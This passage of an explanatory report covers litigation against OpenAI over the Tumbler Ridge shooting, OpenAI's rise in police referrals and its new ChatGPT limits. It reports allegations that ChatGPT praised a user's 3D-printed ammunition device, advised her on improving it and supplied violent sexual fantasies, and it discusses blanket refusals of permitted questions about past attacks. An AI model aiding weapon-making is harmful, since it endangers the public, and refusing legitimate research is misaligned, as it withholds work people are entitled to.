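In April, the families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting, Bond reported. On 2 September, thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints in federal court in San Francisco. This brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The September plaintiffs added the accusation that the people who manage OpenAI's public image had overridden its safety team.

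Eby blamed OpenAI for the second wave of lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he found inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). A day earlier, Kwon had said OpenAI would "continue to engage in good faith" with the legal process. Mediation is normally confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whose account is fairer.

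Eby also said the province would join the litigation if it could do so without hindering the families. The province filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, announced it in a statement reported in Mall's *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026). The province claims that a warning to police could have prevented the shooting. It also says that Altman promised reforms and never followed through, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). If this second claim refers to ChatGPT, it is too sweeping, because OpenAI did release several of the safeguards it had promised.

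The victims are claiming compensation for negligence. The province also wants money, for a replacement school, mental-health care and other costs of the attack. American courts have often refused to make wrongdoers pay for ordinary public services such as policing, so the province may have to show that a new school is a different kind of loss.

The province also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported. This request is the part of the litigation most likely to affect users elsewhere. A judge who granted the order would have to decide what OpenAI must do differently, and perhaps how dangerous a user must seem before the company calls the police. Judges are usually reluctant to dictate a company's procedures in that much detail, so a settlement with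 some outside checking seems more likely than a threshold set by a court.

### The dispute over Chris Lehane

The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged chats and concluded that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". They say the investigators then recommended telling the RCMP, but the global affairs team overruled them. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team. Jay Edelson, the victims' lead lawyer, told Bond that Lehane was thinking about the political fallout instead of the community's safety. Lehane is not a defendant.

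Kwon, who oversees the investigators and the legal department, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane.

The plaintiffs do not claim to know first-hand who made the decision. The key sentence in one complaint, filed by seventh-grade teacher Deidre Rushlow, includes the phrase "on information and belief". Lawyers use this phrase for something their client believes but cannot yet prove, often because the other side has the proof. A lawsuit can begin with such claims, but they are not evidence.

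| Allegation | How firmly the plaintiffs put it, in the passages Bond quotes or summarises | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators found a credible threat | Without the qualifier | The account did not meet the criteria for a referral |
| Investigators recommended telling the RCMP | Without the qualifier | The company considered a referral |
| Lehane, or someone under him, made the decision | On information and belief | Lehane was not involved |
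| Altman ratified it | On information and belief | Kwon's quoted remarks do not name Altman |

Kwon's denial is narrower than the allegation. Rushlow's lawyers wrote that the decision was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command". In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon ruled out Lehane but not specifically his subordinates. He came close to doing so when he said that "political" and "public relations" factors play no part. He also complained of false claims about "individuals who were not involved in the process", a phrase that may have been meant to include Altman.

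The first row of the table may involve less disagreement than it seems to. In June 2025, OpenAI's test required a risk to be both credible and imminent. The investigators could have found the threat credible, and whoever made the decision could have agreed but found no sign that an attack was imminent.

British Columbia's suit gives a slightly different account. It blames company leadership for rejecting the recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, and names Altman among those leaders, according to Bot Mutiny. The province bases this claim on the whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, so its complaint doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's account. The victims' lawyers may have drawn partly on the same few people.

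OpenAI's records from June 2025 could probably settle most of this. They should include the investigators' notes, any written recommendation, the messages among the dozen or so employees who argued about the account, and some record of who closed the case. The plaintiffs can demand these in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over documents and answers questions under oath. Testimony from Lehane, Altman and the investigators would fill some of the gaps. An organisation chart would show whether Kwon is right about the reporting lines, but an executive can influence a decision without managing the people who make it. The chat logs due for release on 8 December won't help here because they contain Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT, not the staff's discussions.

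OpenAI could be liable for a careless decision whichever department made it, so the Lehane question matters more to the size of the damages than to the basic negligence claim. In California, a company generally pays punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if a senior person committed, authorised or ratified it. Rushlow's lawyers probably chose the word "ratified" for Altman because of this rule.

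### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it broke that duty, and that this caused their injuries. Duty may be the hardest part because American courts start from the rule that nobody has to protect a stranger from someone else. For example, if a customer in a bar overhears two men planning a robbery and tells no one, the victim can't sue the customer.

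The main exception is a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, such as the therapist's relationship with a patient in the Tarasoff case. The California Supreme Court explained how to decide whether a duty exists in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who had sexually abused young athletes. A court first asks whether a special relationship, or some other recognised ground, creates a duty. If so, it asks whether policy considerations, such as how foreseeable the harm was and the burden on the defendant, weigh against imposing that duty. The athletes could sue the sport's governing body, which could ban the coach, but not the US Olympic Committee, which was less directly connected to him.

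OpenAI had the power to ban Van Rootselaar and used it, but a ban from ChatGPT doesn't keep someone away from a school the way a ban from a sport keeps a coach away from athletes. The Tumbler Ridge victims also had no connection with OpenAI, whereas the athletes competed under the governing body's rules. A court would have to decide whether running a chatbot in which people confide is similar enough to treating a patient. OpenAI can reply that, unlike a chatbot company, a therapist has only dozens of patients and has met them all.

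The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on the job of watching for violence and did it badly. Under American law, someone who volunteers to protect others must take reasonable care, at least if doing the job badly increases the danger or if people were relying on it. OpenAI did take on the job, but nobody in Tumbler Ridge was relying on it, and it is hard to argue that reviewing the chats and closing the account left the town in more danger than if OpenAI had never looked. A ruling for the plaintiffs on this ground would also give other AI companies a reason to stop watching for violence.

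ChatGPT's replies may give the plaintiffs an easier argument. A company has an ordinary duty to take care with its product, so the plaintiffs would not need to show a special relationship if ChatGPT helped bring about the attack. Judge Corley wrote in her 3 December ruling that ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar are "a central issue in these cases". The responses allegedly include answers to requests for violent sexual fantasies. Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor.

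In November Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported a more direct example. According to The Canadian Press's summary of the article, Van Rootselaar had used a 3D printer to make an ammunition device with the name "Jess" on it, and ChatGPT called it "super cute" and later advised her on how to make it work better. If the chat logs show this exchange, the claim about ChatGPT's replies could be stronger than the claim about OpenAI not calling the police.

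The same goes for aiding and abetting, which usually requires that the defendant knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided the Islamic State by failing to remove its supporters. The Court reasoned that a company doesn't aid a crime just by failing to stop it. Although the case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, that reasoning would help OpenAI, but less so if ChatGPT gave advice on the weapon.

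OpenAI's change to its referral criteria could hurt it in court. Federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from proving negligence by citing safety improvements that a defendant made after an injury, so that companies are not afraid to make them. These rules should cover the spring 2026 safeguards. But according to O'Leary, OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, so the rules may not cover that change, and the plaintiffs could use it as evidence that OpenAI already knew its old criteria were too strict.

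Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI had a duty and made a careless decision, they would have to show that a call to the RCMP would probably have prevented the killings. That will be hard if nobody can establish when Van Rootselaar got the main gun.

### OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in Canada. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reported a first motion on 2 September, the day the thirty new complaints were filed. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that the company had filed dozens of motions by 18 September. Neither article mentions OpenAI arguing that it owed the victims no duty, though the company could still do so later.

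OpenAI's reasons are the usual ones under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets an American judge send a case abroad if another country's courts can hear it fairly and are much better placed to do so. The judge weighs practical matters, such as where the witnesses are, and then each place's interest in the dispute. OpenAI argued that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. It said the case involves the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. It wrote that British Columbia's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state".

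The point about witnesses is a good one, because whether a warning would have stopped the attack depends mostly on people in British Columbia. OpenAI will want to ask why officers who had once taken guns out of that house did not do more. But the witnesses to the decision itself are mainly OpenAI employees. Sharma defended suing in California by saying the alleged decision was made at the company's headquarters, according to a social media post reproduced by Tech Times UK.

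The province's suit, filed three days after Weichel's report, also weakens OpenAI's argument about whose interest is greater. OpenAI had told the court that British Columbia's interests called for a trial there, but the province then chose to sue in San Francisco. Corley has already responded to a similar argument in the dispute over the chat logs, where OpenAI cited the province's privacy law as a reason for secrecy. She answered that no British Columbian "entity or individual has asserted any privacy interest" in more than a month. A motion to move a case involves different legal questions, so her answer is only a hint of how she might rule.

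Both sides have practical reasons to care about the location. Since 1978 Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000, adjusted for inflation, now more than C$400,000. American juries have no such general limit. American plaintiffs can also usually question more of a company's people under oath before trial, which matters when the dispute is over who said what inside OpenAI.

A Canadian court would not necessarily interpret "imminent" more favorably to OpenAI. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man had told a psychiatrist his detailed plan to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the psychiatrist could break confidentiality if there was a clear and imminent risk of serious injury or death to an identifiable person or group. The court added that a threat to kill someone in three years could count as imminent if it was chilling and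 detailed enough. By that standard, an attack eight months away might qualify. But the ruling allowed the psychiatrist to speak and did not say that he had to. The man had also described his intended victims and his method, and it is unclear whether Van Rootselaar described either in a way that pointed to real people.

No ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss had become public by 5 December, when The Canadian Press reported on the chat logs. The two sides have until 17 December to meet about how to file the conversations on weapons and explosives under seal. Bond counted more than 30 other lawsuits over harm linked to chatbots before the September filings, most of them involving ChatGPT. Florida has sued OpenAI and opened a separate criminal investigation.

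### Proposals for a law

A jury could decide that OpenAI was careless with one user in June 2025, but it would not decide what reviewers should do about the next one. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that looks for risks from AI, thinks the government should decide that. Marple told Bond that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. In Marple's view, nobody independent has real authority over these companies, and the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

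Marple has inside knowledge of the work, but seems to have left before the Van Rootselaar decision and adds no new facts about it. The argument about money is also less simple than it sounds. Before the shooting, OpenAI could lose some trust by reporting a user and had little to gain, which would have given it a reason to stay silent. The lawsuits create the opposite incentive. Thirty-seven victims and families have sued OpenAI for not calling the police, and a harmless user who gets a police visit would have a much weaker case against a company that reported in good faith. A company thinking only of its legal bills might therefore report too many people. This is a reason to have an outsider set the threshold, but not necessarily to lower it.

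OpenAI has not publicly opposed a legal duty, and in March it agreed to help draw up recommendations for one. After the province sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company remained committed to working with governments and police. A company can consistently support a future law while denying liability for the past. A clear statute could even help OpenAI, because it could then defend a decision by showing that it had followed the rule.

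Owen and Hayes (2026) made a different proposal to two Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* on 24 February, the day the government met OpenAI in Ottawa. They want an online safety regulator that would see companies' thresholds and how they handle users in other countries, and could punish companies that broke the rules. Companies would have to assess their chatbots' risks, including violence and self-harm, and publish plans to reduce them. Owen and Hayes did not suggest a threshold.

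Like Geist, they warned that mandatory reporting would lead companies to monitor private conversations, which they thought fitted badly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They did not want the law to start with reporting, because a report is made only when harm is already close. They found OpenAI's worry about over-enforcement "not entirely unreasonable" but did not think a company should settle the matter alone. Marple and the two Canadians agree that someone outside the company should check these decisions, but disagree about whether the law should start by requiring more reports.

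Their plan was a recommendation, not a bill, and it would have required some changes to the Online Harms Act, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. That bill covered social media and exempted private messages. A conversation with ChatGPT is at least as private as a message to a friend, so legislators would have to explain why a regulator should oversee one and not the other.

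Owen and Hayes called Canada the only G7 country with neither an online safety regulator nor a law on online harms. This is generous to the United States, where federal regulation has stalled and they rely on two state laws. Neither law would have required OpenAI to call the RCMP. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, lets families sue and requires safety protocols and "crisis referrals", but these referrals send users in distress to a helpline and don't involve reporting dangerous users to the police. The Texas law prohibits AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence but doesn't cover reporting users to the police.

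The European Union's Digital Services Act includes a duty to report threats to life or safety, which is a possible model for legislators in both countries. The duty covers a suspected crime that "is likely to take place" and does not mention imminence, the criterion that caused problems in June 2025. A reviewer applying it to several days of violent scenarios would still have had to decide whether an attack was likely, and might have decided it was not.

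A US law that forced companies to search their customers' messages would also raise a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment limits government searches and courts may treat those companies as the government's agents. Defendants could then ask a judge to throw out the evidence. The law on child abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. A similar law for violent threats would be safer in court, but a company could avoid having to report threats by scanning less. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's first account only because it was scanning.

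## The rise in police referrals in 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals from July to September (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, it was typically making 15 to 30 a year, according to The Wall Street Journal's account of the staff meeting on ten cases. At the July to September rate, OpenAI would make at least 800 referrals a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number.

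OpenAI is almost certainly reporting far more users to police than it did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The size of the increase is hard to estimate, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of the reports were justified.

### Problems with the comparison

The two figures may measure different things. The Journal's figure came up in an argument about users who wrote about violence. OpenAI published the new figure in a post that was also about violence, but one of the two example cases it linked involved cyberstalking. OpenAI also hasn't defined a referral, so if it reports the same user to both the FBI and a local police force, it could count that once or twice.

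The earlier figure came from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and the later one came from OpenAI, which had some reason to count generously because dozens of people had just sued it for failing to call the police. Multiplying a single quarter's figure by four may also misstate the annual total. Threats against schools may be rarer in July and August, when most schools in Canada and the United States are closed. Or OpenAI may have been working through a backlog that quarter, in which case the pace will fall.

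OpenAI also has more users it could report to police. According to the company, ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026. The Information reported that the number was close to 1 billion in late July. In September, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, which may include users of its other products. If the number of users grew by half, referrals per user rose by a factor of about 18 to 36.

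Even if the number of users doubled and half of the new referrals were of a kind that the old count left out, the rate per user would still be nearly seven times what it was.

The cause of the increase is harder to work out. OpenAI loosened its referral criteria some months before the attack. After the attack, pressure from two governments and a growing number of lawsuits gave its staff a strong reason to report doubtful cases. Its software may also have got better at finding dangerous conversations. All of these would raise the number of referrals, and a total for one quarter doesn't show how much each contributed.

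A count of referrals for the last three months of 2025 would help a lot in explaining the rise. OpenAI had probably loosened its criteria by then, and nobody was yet criticising it over Tumbler Ridge. If referrals had already jumped, the new criteria would be the likely cause. If they were still at a few a month, public pressure probably mattered more.

### What the total leaves out

OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but it gave no breakdown to support this. Rijo points out that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or say how many involved threats to particular people or how many led to arrests or charges. It also did not say how many proved unfounded.

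OpenAI promised the Canadian government in February that it would be transparent about its reports to police. But it hasn't listed the countries where it sent referrals, so Canadians can't tell from the total whether the RCMP received 50 of them or none.

A breakdown by type of threat would show whether the extra referrals are the kind the investigators wanted in 2025. Most could concern people planning to attack a school, or people threatening a former partner. Threats against former partners are also serious and probably much more common, but an increase in those referrals would be weaker evidence that OpenAI would now catch someone like Van Rootselaar.

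Referral outcomes would be the most useful data to publish, but they are easy to misread. If police found a real danger in 150 of the 200 cases, OpenAI would look very accurate, but it would probably still be reporting too few people, because many more dangerous users would fall just below its threshold. If police found a real danger in only five, the threshold would look too low to anyone who thinks a mistaken police visit does much harm. With reviewers as good as the strict ones in the invented base-rate example, about 11 of the 200 people reported would actually be planning violence.

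OpenAI may not know what came of its referrals. Police have no general duty to tell a company the outcome of its tip, and they may keep an investigation secret for months. But OpenAI could at least publish how often police report back and what it learns from them.

### Police requests for user data

OpenAI's regular figures on government requests for user data do not fill these gaps because they exclude cases that OpenAI itself refers to police. The table combines two of OpenAI's half-yearly reports with newer figures from its *Trust & transparency* page. Content requests, usually made with a search warrant, are for what a user typed or received, while non-content requests are for details such as a name, email address or payment record.

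| Period | Emergency requests | Emergency requests that led to disclosure | Content requests | Non-content requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 57 |
| July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 | 75 | 224 |
| January–June 2026 | 28 | Not given | 146 | 620 |

Emergency requests nearly tripled between the last two periods. Police may have learned from the news about Tumbler Ridge that ChatGPT conversations can matter in an investigation, but the other kinds of request also rose steeply, so the shooting may not be the reason for the increase.

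In February, for example, OpenAI told the RCMP about Van Rootselaar's accounts on its own initiative, a disclosure that would not appear in the table. In March, a Canadian judge ordered the company to produce the records, and that order is presumably one of the 146 content requests for the first half of 2026. Readers of the figures cannot connect that request to a referral or distinguish it from one in a fraud case. The published figures also stop at the end of June, just before the quarter in which OpenAI counted its 200 referrals.

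The figures do show how cautious OpenAI was with police requests in late 2025. It disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. A warrant compels a company to answer, whereas an emergency disclosure is voluntary. OpenAI has not explained why it disclosed nothing in response to the other nine emergency requests. It may have doubted that the emergencies were real, or found no matching account.

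OpenAI is much more open about its reports of child sexual abuse material, publishing an exact number every six months. It made 126,597 of them to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. That is some 300 for every police referral it counted from July to September. The comparison is a little unfair, because the law requires these reports, and software can often recognise a known image without anyone having to guess at a person's intentions. Still, OpenAI could also publish an exact number of police referrals every six months.

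### The farmer in Brazil

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals help. The better documented one is about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. Police suspect he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting.

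The man wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months. In one message he said he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but that the other man had refused because a child was involved. In another he said he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from. Police believe he also discussed attacks on schools, churches and police officers.

OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. The cybercrime unit of Brazil's justice ministry then sent it to the state police, who arrested the man three days later, on 19 June. Brenno Andrade, who leads the state's cybercrime police, said they had prioritized the case partly because early information suggested that the father meant to kill his son by 20 June. If that is right, the state police received the warning only a few days before the planned killing. It is unclear how far into the two months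 OpenAI noticed the messages, or how long the FBI and the ministry took to pass the information on.

Andrade told reporters that everything OpenAI had reported "was confirmed" when officers arrived. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. The noose is good evidence that the man was thinking of suicide, but much weaker evidence that he was about to kill his son. The bottles could contain poison or something for the farm. In September the police were still waiting for test results and examining his phone.

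The man denies that he meant to harm the boy. His lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. Police held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August without charge, though the investigation continued. He has to wear an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother.

Rijo writes that the lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's answers. The objection is serious because a reply can change the meaning of the message that follows it. A description of a murder would read differently if ChatGPT had agreed to help with a crime novel. The replies could also make him look worse, if ChatGPT had urged him to get help and he had gone back to the details of the killing. Diniz (2026) reported in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that Brazilian experts stressed the need to analyse the complete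 conversations before treating them as evidence.

OpenAI may have left out the replies in order to disclose as little as possible. That would usually be a reasonable way to protect a user's privacy, but here it could have made an innocent man look guiltier. The police may be able to recover both sides of the conversation from his phone, but they had already arrested him, so a fuller referral would have been more useful at the start.

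Given what police knew in June, it is hard to blame OpenAI for reporting the man or the police for acting quickly, because a child's life was possibly at stake and the supposed deadline was days away. It may never be clear whether they prevented a murder. Fifty-four days in custody is also far worse than the brief, upsetting police visit that OpenAI's lawyers worried about in 2025.

The case is weak evidence for the looser criteria. The police had an intended victim and a date, apparently from the man's own messages, so OpenAI might well have reported him under its old rules too. The information reached the state police in mid-June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, which means the best-known example of its referrals working is not one of the 200.

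### The cyberstalking case in Florida

OpenAI's other example is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which the local television station WPBF covered, according to Rijo. The case doesn't by itself support OpenAI's claim about disrupting violent plots, because under Florida law someone can commit cyberstalking by repeatedly sending messages that cause a person serious distress, without threatening to hurt them. A referral in such a case could still prevent violence, since stalkers sometimes go on to attack their victims.

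A company choosing two examples from many would normally pick persuasive ones. OpenAI may have had stronger cases that it could not discuss, since police would not want it to publicise an investigation before a trial. It could also have been limited to cases that reporters had already covered. The public evidence of benefit so far is the case of a man whom police have not charged and a stalking case that may not have involved a plan for violence.

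### Whether the reviewers can keep up

Two hundred referrals in three months is about three every working day. In 2025, the investigations team made roughly one every two or three weeks. Reviewers also have to read the cases they decide not to refer.

The team's workload depends on how many cases it investigates for each one it reports, a figure OpenAI has not published. As a hypothetical example, if the team reports one case in ten and an investigator can properly examine four a day, it would face about 2,000 cases a quarter and need eight full-time investigators. If it reports one in 50, it would face 10,000 cases and need nearly 40 investigators. These estimates exclude the first reviewers, who see many more flags than the investigators do.

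There is some evidence that the staff have struggled. The investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, describes a team that cannot keep up. It opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living". She is describing past work, so conditions may have changed. In August 2025, OpenAI said that "a small team" reviewed threats against other people.

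Referrals may have risen because OpenAI has since hired more reviewers, or because the same reviewers now spend less time on each case and send the doubtful ones to the police. A tired reviewer who is afraid of missing the next school shooter will probably report more people, so in the second case the higher total would be a sign of worse decisions. Outsiders could better tell which happened if they knew the size of the team and the average time it spends on a case.

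Delay is also dangerous. If the tip about the Brazilian farmer had waited in a queue for another week, the state police would have received it after the date they believed he planned to act.

### The October limits on violence and weapons

In the post that gave the referral figure, OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT that don't depend on a person reading the chat in time. Some apply to all users. According to Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about earlier massacres and their perpetrators, even if users could easily find more on other websites. It will not reconstruct an attack, including the attacker's weapons and how the attacker got them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of the harm different attacks caused.

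The rule on comparisons is probably aimed at people like the man in CNA's research who wanted to set a record for killings. Some would-be attackers study earlier attackers closely, and a chatbot that ranks massacres by number of victims could encourage that interest.

OpenAI says the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". This is stricter than its position in April, when it still wanted ChatGPT to answer neutral questions about violence. A criminologist who wants to compare attacks will now have to use other sources. Researchers can find these easily enough, but so can a determined attacker, so the main gain may be that ChatGPT no longer chats with users about an obsession with attacks. Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

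According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will also become more careful with information a user could misuse when that user's recent chats contain signs of possible violence. OpenAI has not defined these signs. The change resembles the safety summaries OpenAI introduced in May, which carry a warning from one conversation to the next.

ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that they could misuse, even if the question "appears harmless", as Chen reported in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). A 16-year-old who hunts with her family in northern British Columbia may find it less useful than her parents do. OpenAI seems to have decided that the limits are worth this drawback, which is small because she can ask her parents.

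These limits work only if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. Its software estimates a user's age from signals such as behaviour, and OpenAI says it has strengthened the software to keep checking new signals. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Mistaking a troubled teenager for an adult is more dangerous, and the teenager has no reason to correct the error. OpenAI has published no figures on how often the software is wrong.

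Van Rootselaar described herself to ChatGPT as a minor, so the limits might have applied to her first account if they had existed in June 2025. By the time of the attack she was 18, and OpenAI would have had to rely on the rules for adults.

The most direct response to a user like her is that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. It is also working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account.

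Pausing an account gives OpenAI an option between ignoring a user and banning her. It might also work better than a ban at keeping her history in one place, where a reviewer could find it, because a user who expects her account back has less reason to open another under a different email address.

Ending a chat also carries risks. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may have nobody else to tell, and being cut off could feel like rejection. He may move to another company's chatbot with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would also not see what he writes next, which could make the danger clear enough to report. The company says it is developing these measures with experts in mental health and violence prevention, but it has not published tests showing what users do after ChatGPT cuts them off. It also doesn't appear to have said whether ending a chat automatically sends the case to a human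 reviewer, which would reduce the risk of missing a danger it should report.

OpenAI said on 30 October that the new safeguards would begin to reach users "in the next few weeks", but gave no dates. Its 16 November announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, included a new detection tool and support for police investigators, but this work concerns abuse material and adds no information about referrals for threats of violence.

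### The promised Community Safety Report

OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report on preventing violence and related problems. It plans to publish the report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and update it every six months. OpenAI says it will explain how its systems detect and investigate dangerous users, give anonymised examples and include "relevant data".

This provides some of the openness that Geist asked for after the shooting, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular numbers. Rijo notes that it did not promise to publish referrals by country, account bans, chats that ChatGPT ended or the error rate of its age-prediction software. The company could keep its promise by publishing another total and a few selected success stories.

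The first edition will cover the quarter with the 200 referrals, so OpenAI could use it to say where they went and what police found. The period it covers is less helpful for explaining the increase, because OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 2026, and the attack and the first lawsuits also came before July. Unless the edition includes figures for earlier periods, readers still won't be able to see when referrals began to rise.
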